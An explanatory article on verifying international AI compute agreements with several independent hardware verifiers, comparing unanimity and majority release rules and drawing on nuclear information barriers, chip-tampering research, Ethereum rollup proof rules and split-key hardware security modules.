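# Redundant independent verifiers: cross-checking verdicts so that one compromised evaluator cannot decide the outcome

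## The problem of relying on one evaluator

In arms control, verification means checking that the parties to an agreement do what they promised. Researchers are now trying to extend it to artificial intelligence by checking what large data centres compute. Suppose two rival states agree to run only AI models that have passed certain safety tests, and never to use those models for banned purposes such as covert influence campaigns. One state, the inspected party, must show the other, the inspecting party, that a particular data centre ran only permitted work. (Much of the technical literature calls the two states the prover and the verifier, but here the verifier is the device that runs the check.) The verifier sits in an isolated room inside the data centre, called the auditing environment, where it reads records of what the computers did and sends out a verdict of pass or fail.

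Those records have to be detailed, so they also have to be secret. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a system for this situation. Cankaya argues that coarse totals, such as the number of operations spent on training a model, reveal little about compliance with rules like those above, and that the hardest violation to catch is the use of an approved model for a banned purpose. To catch that, the verifier must read what people asked the model and what it answered. To confirm that the answers came from the declared model, the verifier must also rerun it, which requires the model's weights. These are the numbers that training produced, and they are what a rival would most like to steal.

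A compromised verifier can give a false verdict or leak what it reads. The inspecting party mainly fears the false verdict. If the inspected party's engineers have gained control of the device, it will report a pass whatever the data centre ran, and the inspecting party will hold back its own AI programme while its rival does not. The inspected party mainly fears the leak, since a machine built by a hostile state would be in its building with its best model in memory. It also has some reason to fear a false verdict, because a rigged device could report a violation that never happened.

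Cankaya accepts that a small leak of hidden data from the data centre's ordinary servers may not matter, and aims only to cap it. But in the auditing environment, where the inspecting party has programmed some of the machines that handle the secrets, a leak of even a few bits could matter.

### Why the parties cannot certify one device

Nuclear arms control has separate terms for the host's and the inspecting party's concerns about a measuring device. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) defines certification as the process by which the host satisfies itself that the device will not reveal secrets. Authentication is the process by which the inspecting party gains confidence that the device's reports are true. The host wants total confidence, while the inspecting party settles for "appropriate" confidence. This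 imbalance is offset because inspections are usually reciprocal, so each party takes both roles, and either can veto a device.

MacArthur and colleagues point out that satisfying one side is fairly easy. In most international safeguards inspections, the inspecting party builds the device and the host can then examine it. In other systems, the host builds it and the inspecting party can examine it, often under tight constraints. When both sides have something serious to lose, each wants to be the last to examine the device in private, because whoever has it last could alter it. Only one side can be last, so this arrangement cannot satisfy both.

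The underlying dispute is over the trusted computing base (TCB), which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. If the parties share a single device, they must all trust the same TCB, including chips that one of them or a third country made. Nuclear laboratories have tried for three decades to build a device whose TCB all parties can trust.

### Three decades of information barriers

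A warhead's radiation reveals details of its design, so an inspector who wants to confirm that an object is a warhead is not allowed to see the measurement. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement, compares it with something the parties agreed on beforehand and displays only the result. One such system, CIVET, runs jointly developed software on simple, inspectable hardware and gives a go or no-go result. Another, the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS) of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, compares an object's gamma-ray counts in only 16 energy bands with a stored template from a known warhead. TRIS descends from a system that the US warhead plant at Pantex began using on plutonium components in 1994.

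Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, went further in the direction of simplicity and built a prototype around an Apple IIe home computer. Its processor, the 6502, has about 4,200 transistors, each enormous by modern standards. Their reasoning was partly historical: people who designed a processor long before anyone imagined it in a warhead inspection are unlikely to have hidden a switch in it for that purpose. The calculation is small enough for such a machine. In a later version with 12 energy bands, which Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, describe, it comes to one sum:

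χ² = Σ (Nᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ, for i = 1 to 12

Nᵢ is the count in band i for the inspected object, and Tᵢ is the count in the same band for the template. The object passes if the sum is below an agreed threshold. With a threshold of 30, a genuine item fails about once in a thousand measurements. A 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball passed all 100 trials comfortably.

Even this level of simplicity has not produced mutual trust. Glaser and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody had yet authenticated an information barrier. They know of one case in which the United States, as host, certified a barrier for use on a classified object with Russian visitors in the room, but the visitors could not authenticate it. Kütt and Glaser attributed the difficulty to hidden switches and side channels (unintended routes, such as timing or radio emissions, by which information can escape). Research groups had built several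 prototypes but could not easily demonstrate that these had no hidden switches or side channels.

More recent work has begun to divide the device between the parties. In *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024), the host supplies the hardware that handles secret data, and the inspecting party supplies the program that runs on it. Each party also brings its own unit for receiving the result. But the secret measurement still passes through a single processor, and the inspecting party has to trust that the host's hardware runs the program faithfully.

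### Choosing a copy at random

MacArthur and colleagues proposed a way to avoid the dispute over last access. The two parties design the system together, and the host certifies several copies. The inspecting party then randomly picks one copy to use in the inspection and one or more to take home and dismantle. Any spares are stored under joint seal. Before the inspection, both sides test the chosen copy in the host's facility. The host keeps its assurance because it certified every copy and no copy returns from the inspecting party's laboratory. The inspecting party can dismantle a machine that the host could not have identified in advance.

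How well that works depends on how many copies there are and how many are dismantled. Suppose there are ten copies, of which the inspecting party uses one and dismantles one. A cheating host does best to doctor five. It succeeds if the copy in use is doctored and the dismantled copy is clean, which happens with probability 5/10 × 5/9, or about 28%. If the inspecting party dismantles four copies instead, the host does best to doctor only two, and its chance of success drops to about 11%.

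The calculation assumes that dismantling a doctored copy reveals the tampering. If it does not, the host can doctor all ten without being caught. Random choice also does not protect against a weakness in the shared design, because every copy would contain it, including those in the inspecting party's laboratory.

Someone also has to watch over every copy from certification until the inspection, or until it reaches the laboratory, which MacArthur and colleagues concede can become cumbersome and expensive. Testing the chosen copy is hard because the natural test objects are kilograms of weapons material that the host owns, in a building that the host controls, so the host is likely to know which test object is being used. MacArthur and colleagues also assume that both governments are committed to the agreement, and leave aside the case where one is not.

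### Chip alterations that inspection can miss

Whether dismantling exposes tampering depends largely on the chips. Designers build digital circuits from standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each perform one logical operation. Most design companies send the layout to an outside factory, and anyone with access to the file on the way can swap one cell for another. To check the finished chip, an inspector can strip it down, photograph it with an electron microscope and compare the images with the layout.

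In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) tested how far that comparison can be trusted. They used published microscope images of four chips, made with 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre technology. For every pair of cells with the same width but different functions, they compared the positions of the vertical connections, which show up as bright dots. In all four chips they found pairs that nobody could reliably tell apart. Usually the two cells were logical opposites; for example, one passes a bit on unchanged and the other flips it. The problem was clearly worst in the 28-nanometre chip. By swapping such cells, they then built a backdoor into the design of a small processor. It could give an attacker privileges that the processor should refuse, and inspection with images of this kind would not have revealed it.

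The same study's method found every swap that an earlier team had planted, more or less at random, in the four chips. It also lists the look-alike pairs, so a careful designer can leave them out with little drawback. Inspection fails against a well-chosen swap in a design that still contains such pairs. But the study covers only attackers who exchange cells from the standard library. Dorschel and colleagues see no practical defence against a factory that is free to make any change it likes.

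A factory can, for instance, change a chip's dopants, the trace impurities that determine how its transistors behave, without altering any visible structure. Cankaya calls such changes nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. Dorschel and colleagues say that some imaging methods can reveal dopants, but that applying them evenly across a whole chip would be costly and difficult. This difference matters less for a treaty because high-resolution inspection normally destroys the chip, so inspectors have to infer the state of the chips they will rely on from the ones they have destroyed. Methods that leave the chip intact either show less detail or need a particle accelerator as a light source. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed countermeasures from design through to manufacture and found that none gives enough protection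 on its own.

All this applies even more to AI. A barrier for warheads has to evaluate a sum over a dozen numbers, while a verifier for a data centre has to piece together network traffic, rerun a large model and judge whether the output breaks a rule. Doing this at a useful speed takes chips with billions of transistors. Cankaya thinks only formally verified logic, meaning circuits or code mathematically proven to behave correctly, can withstand software attacks by a leading state, and such proofs are feasible only for very small systems. Trusted execution environments, the sealed areas in some commercial processors, do not solve the problem because they require trust in the vendor. Cankaya therefore advises the field to put very little effort into processors that two rivals could both trust.

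*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) proposes a shared evaluator built from narrow-purpose verification hardware and a "mutually verified data center" for confidential computations. It says such a scheme could work within a few years if governments made a serious effort. If that is right, one evaluator might be enough. The nuclear record is a reason for doubt, because that effort dealt with much simpler machines and lasted much longer.

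### Running one check on several devices

Each party can instead bring a verifier that it trusts, usually because it built the device itself, so the parties don't need to find one device that both trust. Cankaya's design calls for at least three verifiers, one trusted by the inspected party, one by the inspecting party and one by a third party, with different hardware, software and suppliers. All of them receive the same records and run the same check, and no result leaves the room unless they agree. To obtain a false pass, the inspected party would have to corrupt a machine that its rival built and guards, and a false accusation would be released only if the inspected party's own machine returned the same verdict. Both sides still need to inspect some parts together, but these are simple optical components, such as splitters that copy a beam of light, with no logic in which to hide anything.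 Requiring agreement does not by itself stop leaks. The inspected party's secrets are now in several machines, most of which it did not build, so it must also be able to see and control everything that comes out of them.

This is a different kind of redundancy from the one that Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, recommend. They list six largely independent ways to learn what a data centre is doing:

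- security features built into the AI chips
- taps on the network between chips
- analog sensors, such as power meters
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Each layer uses different evidence and, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own. Redundant verifiers, by contrast, all answer the same question from the same evidence.

Redundant verifiers and layered verification mechanisms catch different failures. If the inspected party runs a banned workload on machines whose records never reach the auditing environment, three honest verifiers will agree on a pass because the records they see contain no violation. A power meter or a disgruntled engineer might still reveal the workload. If the records are complete but someone has tampered with the device that evaluates them, power readings will probably look normal, since the data centre did roughly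 as much work as it declared. A second verifier checking the same records is the more direct remedy in that case. Layering also does not remove the reliance on a single evaluator. In the scheme of Baker and colleagues, some computer still has to analyse the data from the taps and sensors confidentially, and both sides have to trust its report.

### What it takes to deter a cheat

No arrangement of devices will stop every conceivable attack by a state with the best hackers in the world. Cankaya argues that it does not need to, and borrows the idea of a covert adversary from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. A covert adversary is willing to cheat but wants to avoid being caught. If q is the probability of detection, C the cost of being caught and G the expected gain from cheating, then cheating does not pay when

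q × C > G

Suppose a state would gain 10 units (on an arbitrary scale) from secret work and lose 60 if its rival found out. It will hold back if the chance of detection is above one in six, about 17%. If one in a thousand of its workloads breaks the rules and the verifiers check a random sample of n workloads, the chance that the sample contains at least one violation is 1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ. With 100 checks, this chance is about 10% and the expected loss is roughly 6, so the state gains by cheating. With 300 checks, the chance is 26% and the expected loss is about 16, so the state will hold back.

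That result depends on an honest verifier. If the cheating state believes it has an even chance of controlling the only verifier, the probability of detection falls from 26% to 13% and the expected loss falls to about 8, too little to deter cheating. A larger sample cannot fully make up for this, because a captured device will pass everything it is shown. With three verifiers that must agree, the state already controls the one it brought, so it needs to capture the other two. If it has an even chance with each and the attempts are independent, it captures both a quarter of the time. The probability of detection is then about 19% and the expected loss nearly 12, enough to deter cheating. If both devices have the same flaw, the state again has an even chance of controlling the outcome, and the extra verifier adds no protection.

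The same reasoning applies to the inspecting party, which would like to steal secrets but doesn't want to be caught. It applies less well to a government that has decided to leave the agreement anyway, or one that can pass off every anomaly as a malfunction. Cankaya notes that a state could also build a replica of the whole arrangement and practise in secret until it had a reliable attack, though the attack would have to get through every layer at once each time the state used it.

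### How far the designs have come

The main design of this kind for AI is new. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in the United States, published Cankaya's paper as a working draft on 23 June 2026, and much of it consists of questions to specialists about what it gets wrong. *If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language account that Cankaya reviewed, stresses at his request that this is a proposal and that many pieces still need extensive work. Neither the draft nor the account reports a test of three mutually distrusting verifiers on a real workload.

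*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) specifies one component in more detail, a device at the boundary of a data centre that turns all traffic into commitments, which are cryptographic fingerprints that fix a record without revealing it. Each party can check the other's processors by watching copies of their output. Cankaya and colleagues have so far run the device only as a Python simulation, at about 39 megabits per second. A single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. They expect dedicated hardware to close the gap, since other groups have built similar equipment that runs at full speed, but they say the design still needs to be tested empirically and attacked by specialists. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes another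 architecture in which neither party has to trust the other's hardware.

Engineers have started building physical versions of some of the parts. The hardware firm Amodo is building a pilot system that taps the network of a rack of Nvidia H200 processors and recomputes their work, according to its article *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (summer 2026 or later). A startup, Lucid Computing, runs a testbed in which a government-funded team attacks verification mechanisms and publishes the results, including the failures. Amodo does not describe either project as a set of verifiers built by rivals that must agree before anything is released.

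## Choosing how many verifiers to run and how many must agree

When several verifiers run the same check, the parties must decide how many have to agree before a result leaves the auditing environment. A component called the comparator applies this release rule. With three verifiers, it could release the first verdict to arrive, a verdict that two agree on, or only a verdict that all three agree on. The table shows what one compromised verifier can do under each rule if the other two are honest.

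| One compromised verifier can | Any one | Two of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass a violation | Yes | No | No |
| raise a false alarm | Yes | No | No |
| leak secrets through the result | Yes, as much as the format can hold | At most one bit per check, if outsiders see that it disagreed | One bit per check |
| block a result | No | No | Yes |

A pass-or-fail verdict can leak only one bit, but a list of suspect records can leak far more, because a corrupt device can vary which records it names. If all three devices must agree, the corrupt device can no longer control the list, because the inspected party's own device has to produce the same one. The corrupt device can still block the result by deliberately giving a wrong answer, which Cankaya points out leaks one bit each time. The parties would therefore set a limit on such faults in advance and treat anything above it as suspicious.

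### The case for unanimity

The main argument for Cankaya's rule that all the verifiers must agree is that each party then has to trust only its own device. If that device is honest, no false verdict can get out, even if the other two are corrupt.

A majority rule gives up this protection, because any two devices can overrule the third. The inspected party could get a false pass by corrupting only the third party's device, or by winning over the government that built it. The inspecting party could release a false accusation in the same way. Whenever the two rivals disagree, the third party's device decides, so both have to trust it, even though they brought separate devices to avoid having to trust a shared one.

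Requiring unanimity blocks false verdicts, but it also lets any party block a true one. Suppose the inspected party has broken the rules and two verifiers return a fail. The inspected party can make its own verifier return a pass, so that no verdict is released. The inspecting party learns that the devices disagreed, but it has no confirmed violation to show to anyone else.

### Why silence cannot count as a pass

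This drawback is tolerable only if a missing result never counts as a pass. Otherwise, the inspected party could hide any violation by making its own verifier disagree or crash, and the strictest rule would protect the inspecting party no better than the weakest one. In Cankaya's design, a cheat gains nothing by shutting down the inspecting party's devices, because the inspecting party would notice that the expected results had stopped. The cheat would have to make those devices produce convincing false results.

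Silence can't count as a fail either, because the inspecting party could then make a false accusation by blocking the check. A blocked check needs its own status, "no result", which leads to an investigation. It also needs a deadline, so that a party can't leave it pending forever.

If the inspected party cannot supply a record that matches its earlier commitment, Cankaya treats the missing evidence as an outright failure, because that party was responsible for keeping the record.

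### What a third device adds

Two verifiers, one from each rival, would give both sides the protection described above. A third mainly helps to show which one is wrong when they disagree, because two conflicting verdicts aren't enough to tell. If three verifiers split two against one, the one in the minority is probably faulty. If each verifier independently has a 1% chance of being faulty, and faulty verifiers all give the same wrong answer, the one in the minority is the faulty one in 99% of such splits.

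Those odds do not hold if the inspected party is cheating, because it then controls its own device from the start. A two-to-one vote for a pass could mean that the inspecting party's verifier has malfunctioned, or that the inspected party has also corrupted the third device. Investigators can use the vote to decide which device to examine first, but not to determine which explanation is correct.

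The third device also makes a false pass harder to get, since a cheating state has to corrupt two foreign devices instead of one. But it adds another device that can block a result and that reads the inspected party's secrets.

### The chance of a wrong verdict

The same trade-off can be put into numbers for any group of verifiers. Suppose there are n of them, at least k must agree, and each is compromised with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that exactly i are compromised is

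C(n, i) × qⁱ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i devices out of n. In the worst case, all the compromised devices work together. They can release a wrong verdict if there are at least k of them, so the chance of that is

P(wrong) = Σ C(n, i) × qⁱ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i = k to n

They can block a result if fewer than k honest devices remain, which takes at least n − k + 1 compromised ones. The chance of a block is the same sum, starting from i = n − k + 1. With q at 1%, the results are:

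| Rule | Wrong verdict possible | Block possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 2.97% | 0.0001% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.0298% | 0.0298% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0001% | 2.97% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.000005% | 0.098% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00000001% | 4.90% |

If three verifiers must all agree, a wrong verdict is possible in one case in a million, but a compromised verifier could block the verdict in almost 3% of cases. Requiring only two of the three to agree makes blocks about 100 times rarer but wrong verdicts about 300 times more likely.

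Four-of-five does better than three-of-three on both counts. But it lets four devices overrule the fifth, which might be the only one a particular party trusts. A mixed rule could avoid this by requiring agreement from both rivals' devices and most of the neutral ones.

The table also understates the risk of majority voting, because it gives every verifier the same 1% chance of being compromised. A state that wants a false pass already controls its own verifier. Under unanimity it must corrupt both of the others, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. Under two-of-three it needs only one of them, and the probability is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. A false pass is the attack that matters most to the inspecting party, and it is about 200 times more likely to succeed under the majority rule.

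All these figures assume independence. If one hidden flaw affects all three devices, the chance of a wrong verdict under unanimity could be close to 1% instead of one in a million.

### Planning for a fixed number of bad devices

Engineers who build fault-tolerant computers often assume that up to f devices are bad, rather than using probabilities, and work out how many devices they need in total. That number depends on what the system has to do.

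- **f + 1 devices** are enough to prevent a false result if all must agree, because at least one of them is honest. A single bad device can still stop everything.
- **2f + 1 devices** are enough to get a correct result in spite of the bad ones, provided that a reliable comparator collects the verdicts. The f + 1 honest devices outnumber the f bad ones.
- **3f + 1 devices** are necessary if there is no such comparator and the devices must settle the result by exchanging messages that may arrive late.

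The last number arises because a device cannot tell a failed partner from a slow one. If f of N devices may never answer, each device must be ready to act on N − f answers. The f missing devices might be working but slow, in which case f of the answers that did arrive could be false. The other N − 2f answers must outnumber the false ones, so N must be greater than 3f.

For one bad device, the three totals are two, three and four. Cankaya's system uses three verifiers and stops when their verdicts differ, so it can prevent a false verdict even if two are bad, but cannot guarantee a result if even one is. It does not need a fourth device because the verifiers never have to reach a decision among themselves. Optical splitters send the same input to every verifier and show the output to both parties, so nobody has to trust one device's report of what another received or answered.

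### Combining the rule with random sampling

Verifiers can rerun only a small part of what a data centre does, so the release rule is only half of the calculation. As in the earlier deterrence example, n random checks pick at least one violation with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the share of workloads that break the rules. The formula also works in reverse. If n checks find nothing, the inspecting party can be 95% confident that the share of violations is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. Cankaya tabulates both:

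| Checks | Chance of detection if 0.1% break the rules | Chance of detection if 1% break the rules | 95% confidence that violations are below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 26% | 95% | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 95% | almost 100% | 0.1% |

The formula does not depend on the size of the data centre, so three thousand checks give the same assurance about a million workloads as about a billion. For this reason, Cankaya expects the overhead to stay low.

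Even a low violation rate can mean many violations, though. Cankaya gives an example using zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that show a statement is true without revealing anything else, and which might one day replace verifiers that read the secrets. In the example, 200,000 processors serve about 17 billion requests a day, and 100 processors produce about 11,000 proofs. A day with no violations found rules out, with 95% confidence, a violation rate above 0.028%, but a rate of 0.028% would still mean nearly five million violations a day.

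A covert influence campaign might need far fewer requests. If it used 10,000 a day, one day's audit would have only about a 0.6% chance of picking one of them, but a year of daily audits would have about a 91% chance. A state that could not risk being caught even once would have to take the yearly figure seriously.

Cankaya's table assumes that every check finds a violation if there is one. Two things can go wrong with that, and they have different effects. Suppose each honest check recognises a violation with probability d, while the cheating state has a probability c of controlling what the verifiers release throughout the audit. The chance of detection is then

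(1 − c) × [1 − (1 − d × p)ⁿ]

More checks can make up for a low d, but no number of checks can make up for c. If the violation rate is 0.1% and checks miss half of the violations they cover, 3,000 checks detect the cheating 78% of the time, compared with 95% if they missed none. Doubling the number of checks to 6,000 brings detection back to 95%.

How much the release rule matters therefore depends on how easy the devices are to corrupt. If d is 1 and the state has a 1% chance of corrupting each foreign device, 3,000 checks detect the cheating 95.0% of the time under unanimity and 93.1% under two-of-three. That difference would rarely change a government's decision. If the chance is 50%, detection falls to 71% under unanimity and 24% under two-of-three. Unanimity is most valuable in the case Cankaya assumes, where the opponents have the best hackers in the world.

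Sampling makes unanimity harder to run, however, because small random errors add up. Suppose each verifier errs by accident once in 10,000 checks. In an audit of 3,000 checks, there is a 59% chance that at least one of the three will err and block a result. Under two-of-three, accidental errors would let a wrong result through in about one such audit in 11,000. A unanimous system needs either verifiers that almost never err or a quick way to resolve accidental disagreements.

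### Graded rules on Ethereum

Most of the practical experience with rules of this kind comes from blockchains, especially Ethereum. To save costs, networks called rollups process transactions outside Ethereum and regularly post a short summary of the resulting balances to it. A program on Ethereum pays out withdrawals according to these summaries, so a false summary could let a thief empty the rollup. The program needs a way to check summaries that still works if any one piece of software has a bug.

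Justin Drake proposed a simple form of unanimity in *2FA zk-rollups using SGX*. Each summary would need both a zero-knowledge proof and a signature from SGX, Intel's trusted execution environment (TEE). Drake argued that the second requirement could only improve safety and would barely reduce reliability. The safety argument depends on the SGX devices holding none of the application's secrets, which would not be true of verifiers in a data centre.

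One reply to the post objected instead that if a rollup uses two proof systems, a flaw in one could go unnoticed until someone breaks both. With only one system, attackers would probably strike early, while the rollup holds little money, and its operators would learn of the flaw. Drake answered by proposing a steadily growing reward for anyone who breaks either system. A treaty would face the same problem, because agreement among three verifiers does not show that all three are sound.

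Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, later suggested a rule in which the waiting time depends on how much the verifiers agree. *A simple L2 security and finalization roadmap* combines three ways of checking a summary: a zero-knowledge proof, a TEE, and an "optimistic" system, which accepts a summary unless someone shows that it is wrong. If the zero-knowledge proof and the TEE both approve the summary, it becomes final at once. If only one of them approves it, it becomes final after seven days, and only if the optimistic system also clearly supports it.

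Buterin derives this rule from three requirements. Imagine that each system has a number of votes and that two votes make a summary final.

- For withdrawals to be fast, the zero-knowledge proof and the TEE must have at least two votes between them, because everything else is too slow.
- The TEE and a council of human overseers must have fewer than two votes between them, because neither is trustworthy enough to override the other systems.
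- The zero-knowledge proof must have fewer than two votes, because such systems still have too many bugs.

With three votes in total, the only solution is one each for the zero-knowledge proof, the TEE and the optimistic system, and none for the council.

A data centre treaty could use a waiting period for verdicts. If only two of three verifiers agreed, the parties could hold the result back and review it before acting. A delay after release would not help with leaks, since nobody can take back a leaked secret.

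The k-of-n problem is simplest in the case of human overseers. *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* (Buterin, 2025) assumes that each member of a rollup's council has an independent 10% chance of "breaking", which covers both signing something wrong and failing to sign something right. If four of seven members can overrule the proof system, the rollup has a 0.27% chance of failing, however good the proofs are. If overruling takes six of eight, the chance that members can force a wrong answer falls to 0.0023%, but there is a 3.8% chance that three or more will break, leaving too few to correct a faulty proof.

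The best arrangement depends on how likely the proof system is to fail. According to Buterin's formulas, the six-of-eight council is better than the four-of-seven council once that chance is below about 7%. Removing the council's power to overrule makes sense only once the chance is below about 0.0024%, or one in 41,000. Buterin calls the assumptions very imperfect, since council members could collude or fall victim to the same hack.

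Buterin also deals with the worry that six members may be too slow to sign in an emergency. Any single member could be allowed to delay withdrawals by a week or two, which would give the others time to act. A treaty could similarly let one party's objection delay a result for a fixed period instead of blocking it forever.

### Base and the Azul upgrade

Base, a rollup associated with the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, uses a graded rule in which the waiting time depends on how many proofs a summary has. The rule came with an upgrade called Azul, which Base lists as taking effect on its main network on 28 May 2026. A TEE in Amazon's cloud recomputes a batch of transactions and signs the result, and anyone can add a zero-knowledge proof. Under the rules in Base's *Proof Contracts*, a summary with no proof never becomes final, one with a single proof originally took seven days, and one with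 both takes one day. Base's *Faster Withdrawals* records that the next upgrade, Beryl, cut the seven days to five.

Before Azul, a summary became final unless someone challenged it. Base acknowledges that a false one could have got through if challengers had run out of money to fight every dispute. Azul requires at least one positive proof, but Buterin wanted more: a second system to support any summary that had only one proof. In Azul, one proof is enough if nobody refutes it within five days, so a corrupt TEE could still get a false summary through if every challenger failed to notice or act.

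Base has two safeguards against this. A zero-knowledge proof can overrule a TEE, but not the other way round. If someone produces two contradictory proofs from the same system, the program stops accepting that system's proofs until the operators repair or replace it.

Base (2026) says in *Introducing Base Beryl* that withdrawals rarely take the quicker path because zero-knowledge proofs are expensive to produce. Most withdrawals therefore depend on one proof and a wait. This suggests that people will usually skip a second check that is optional and expensive. Treaty drafters who want several verifiers to agree would do better to require agreement every time and save money by checking fewer workloads.

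The two proof systems are also not fully independent. According to L2BEAT's *Base Chain*, an outside assessment of the rollup, the five-day and one-day waits were still in force in October 2026. The assessment also notes that a group controlled by Coinbase can change the list of approved TEEs on its own. That group and a separate security council can together replace the entire checking program without delay, so anyone who captured both groups would not need to break either proof system.

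Azul's first months also brought two long interruptions. A fault in the TEEs stopped new summaries the day after the launch and delayed withdrawals for about a day and a half, according to IsDown's *Base Mainnet Withdrawal Delay* (2026). The rule would also have accepted zero-knowledge proofs, but these did not keep the service running because Base's normal process starts with a TEE proof. On 8 and 9 October, L2BEAT recorded a gap of more than 23 hours between summaries, which normally arrive about every 48 minutes. Pingoru's *Base Sepolia public RPC delayed responses* (2026) lists a halt in proposals on 9 October but gives no cause. These accounts describe failures to produce a result under a rule that requires only one proof, and none mentions a false summary.

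## Building verifiers that do not share a weakness

Most of the calculations for the release rules assumed that verifiers fail independently, which they can do only if they share no weakness. Cankaya therefore wants them to have as little code and architecture in common as possible.

A difference at one layer of a computer protects only against attacks on that layer. Tandem's Integrity S2, a commercial fault-tolerant computer, ran the same instructions on three synchronised processors and took the majority result, so it could keep working if one failed. But Cox, Evans and colleagues point out in *N-Variant Systems* that all three ran the same software, so an attacker who found a hole in it could exploit all three at once. The table lists the layers at which verifiers can differ.

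| Layer | What a difference here can stop | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chip supplier and factory | A malicious circuit added at one factory | Separate supply chains, and fewer chips to choose from |
| Processor design | A flaw or backdoor in one design | A separate build of the program for each design, and the speed of the slowest |
| Operating system | A break-in that relies on one system's flaws | More systems to maintain, and false alarms from details such as timestamps |
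| Compiler | A backdoor that one compiler inserts | More testing, and possible differences in rounding |
| Libraries | A bug in one package for arithmetic or reading files | Replacement code, and possible differences in rounding |
| Development team | One team's mistakes or sabotage | Writing the program several times |
| Method of checking | A flaw in the method itself | For cryptographic proofs, much more computing time than the original work |

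### Processors that outvote each other

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change hidden in a chip, and buyers can't rule one out by inspection. *SAFER PATH*, a 2012 paper by Beaumont, Hopkins and Newby of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation, describes a way to compute safely on chips that might contain one. Three processors run the same program in step. Whenever the program reads or writes memory, a small trusted controller compares their requests. If at least two match, the controller carries out the matching request. If all three differ, it cancels the request and resets the processors.

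Voting does not stop a processor from leaking its data through a side channel. The controller therefore moves the program between banks as it runs, so that each processor handles only fragments. In a test that generated encryption keys, no processor handled more than 32 consecutive bits of key material. The switching made the program about 2.3 times slower, while voting alone did not slow it.

The defence works only if the processors do not all contain the same Trojan. The prototype used 30 identical cores on a single FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can configure, so it tested the voting and switching but not the diversity. The program still ran correctly when Beaumont and colleagues made one processor in a bank misbehave, but when they made two misbehave in the same way, those two outvoted the one still working correctly.

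A year later, in *Hardware Trojan Resistant Computation using Heterogeneous COTS Processors*, the same team (Beaumont, Hopkins and Newby, 2013) combined three different processor designs: a SPARC processor, a MIPS-based one and a tiny third design. These ran at different speeds, so the controller waited until all three had made the same request. In this version, the system halted if any processor disagreed with the others. Finding the prime numbers below 5,000 took 1,436 seconds, compared with 732 seconds for the slowest processor working alone. All the processors were still on one FPGA, so a Trojan in that chip could have affected all three.

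*Software Variants for Hardware Trojan Detection and Resilience in COTS Processors* (2021) criticises SAFER PATH for needing several processors and changes to the hardware, and proposes a defence in software alone. For rival states, the extra processors are less of a problem than the controller, which everyone has to trust, although it is easier to check because it is less than half the size of a single core. Cankaya avoids such a shared controller by having the parties' own devices check each other's outputs.

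The Boeing 777 already uses this kind of diversity. Its primary flight computer has three kinds of processor, dissimilar software and majority voting, according to Beaumont and colleagues. The system is designed for reliability and votes only on outputs, so it protects against transient faults but not against a Trojan that leaks data. An aircraft also needs a majority rule because it has to keep flying when its processors disagree, whereas a verifier can withhold its result until the disagreement is investigated.

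### Splitting a key between chips

Processors that all run the same program also see the same secrets, unless the program keeps moving between them. Mavroudis, Cerulli and colleagues (2017), in *A Touch of Evil*, avoid this by giving each chip only a share of the secret. Their system, Myst, does the job of a hardware security module, a device that stores cryptographic keys and uses them to decrypt or sign. The key stays safe as long as one chip in the group is honest, even if nobody knows which one. Three chips create a key together in four steps:

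1. Each chip picks a random secret number xᵢ and computes Yᵢ = xᵢG, where G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. Computing Yᵢ from xᵢ is easy, but working backwards is infeasible.
2. Each chip sends the others a hash of its Yᵢ, which commits it to that value.
3. The chips then reveal their Yᵢ and check them against the hashes.
4. The sum Y = Y₁ + Y₂ + Y₃ becomes the public key. The private key is x = x₁ + x₂ + x₃, a number that no chip ever holds.

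Without the hashes, a malicious chip could wait for the other two values and then choose its own so that the sum matched a private key it already knew.

Decryption also leaves the shares where they are. To encrypt a message m, written as a point on the curve, the sender picks a random number r and sends C₁ = rG and C₂ = m + rY. Each chip returns −xᵢC₁, and the computer that asked for the decryption adds the three results to C₂:

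C₂ − (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)C₁ = m + rxG − xrG = m

Mavroudis and colleagues built a circuit board with 120 smartcard chips in 40 groups of three, with chips from different manufacturers in each group. A decryption took 119 milliseconds and a signature about 517, and neither time rose noticeably as they enlarged the group to ten chips. Creating a key takes more messages between the chips, and three chips took 303 milliseconds longer than one. All 40 groups together performed 315 decryptions or 77 signatures a second.

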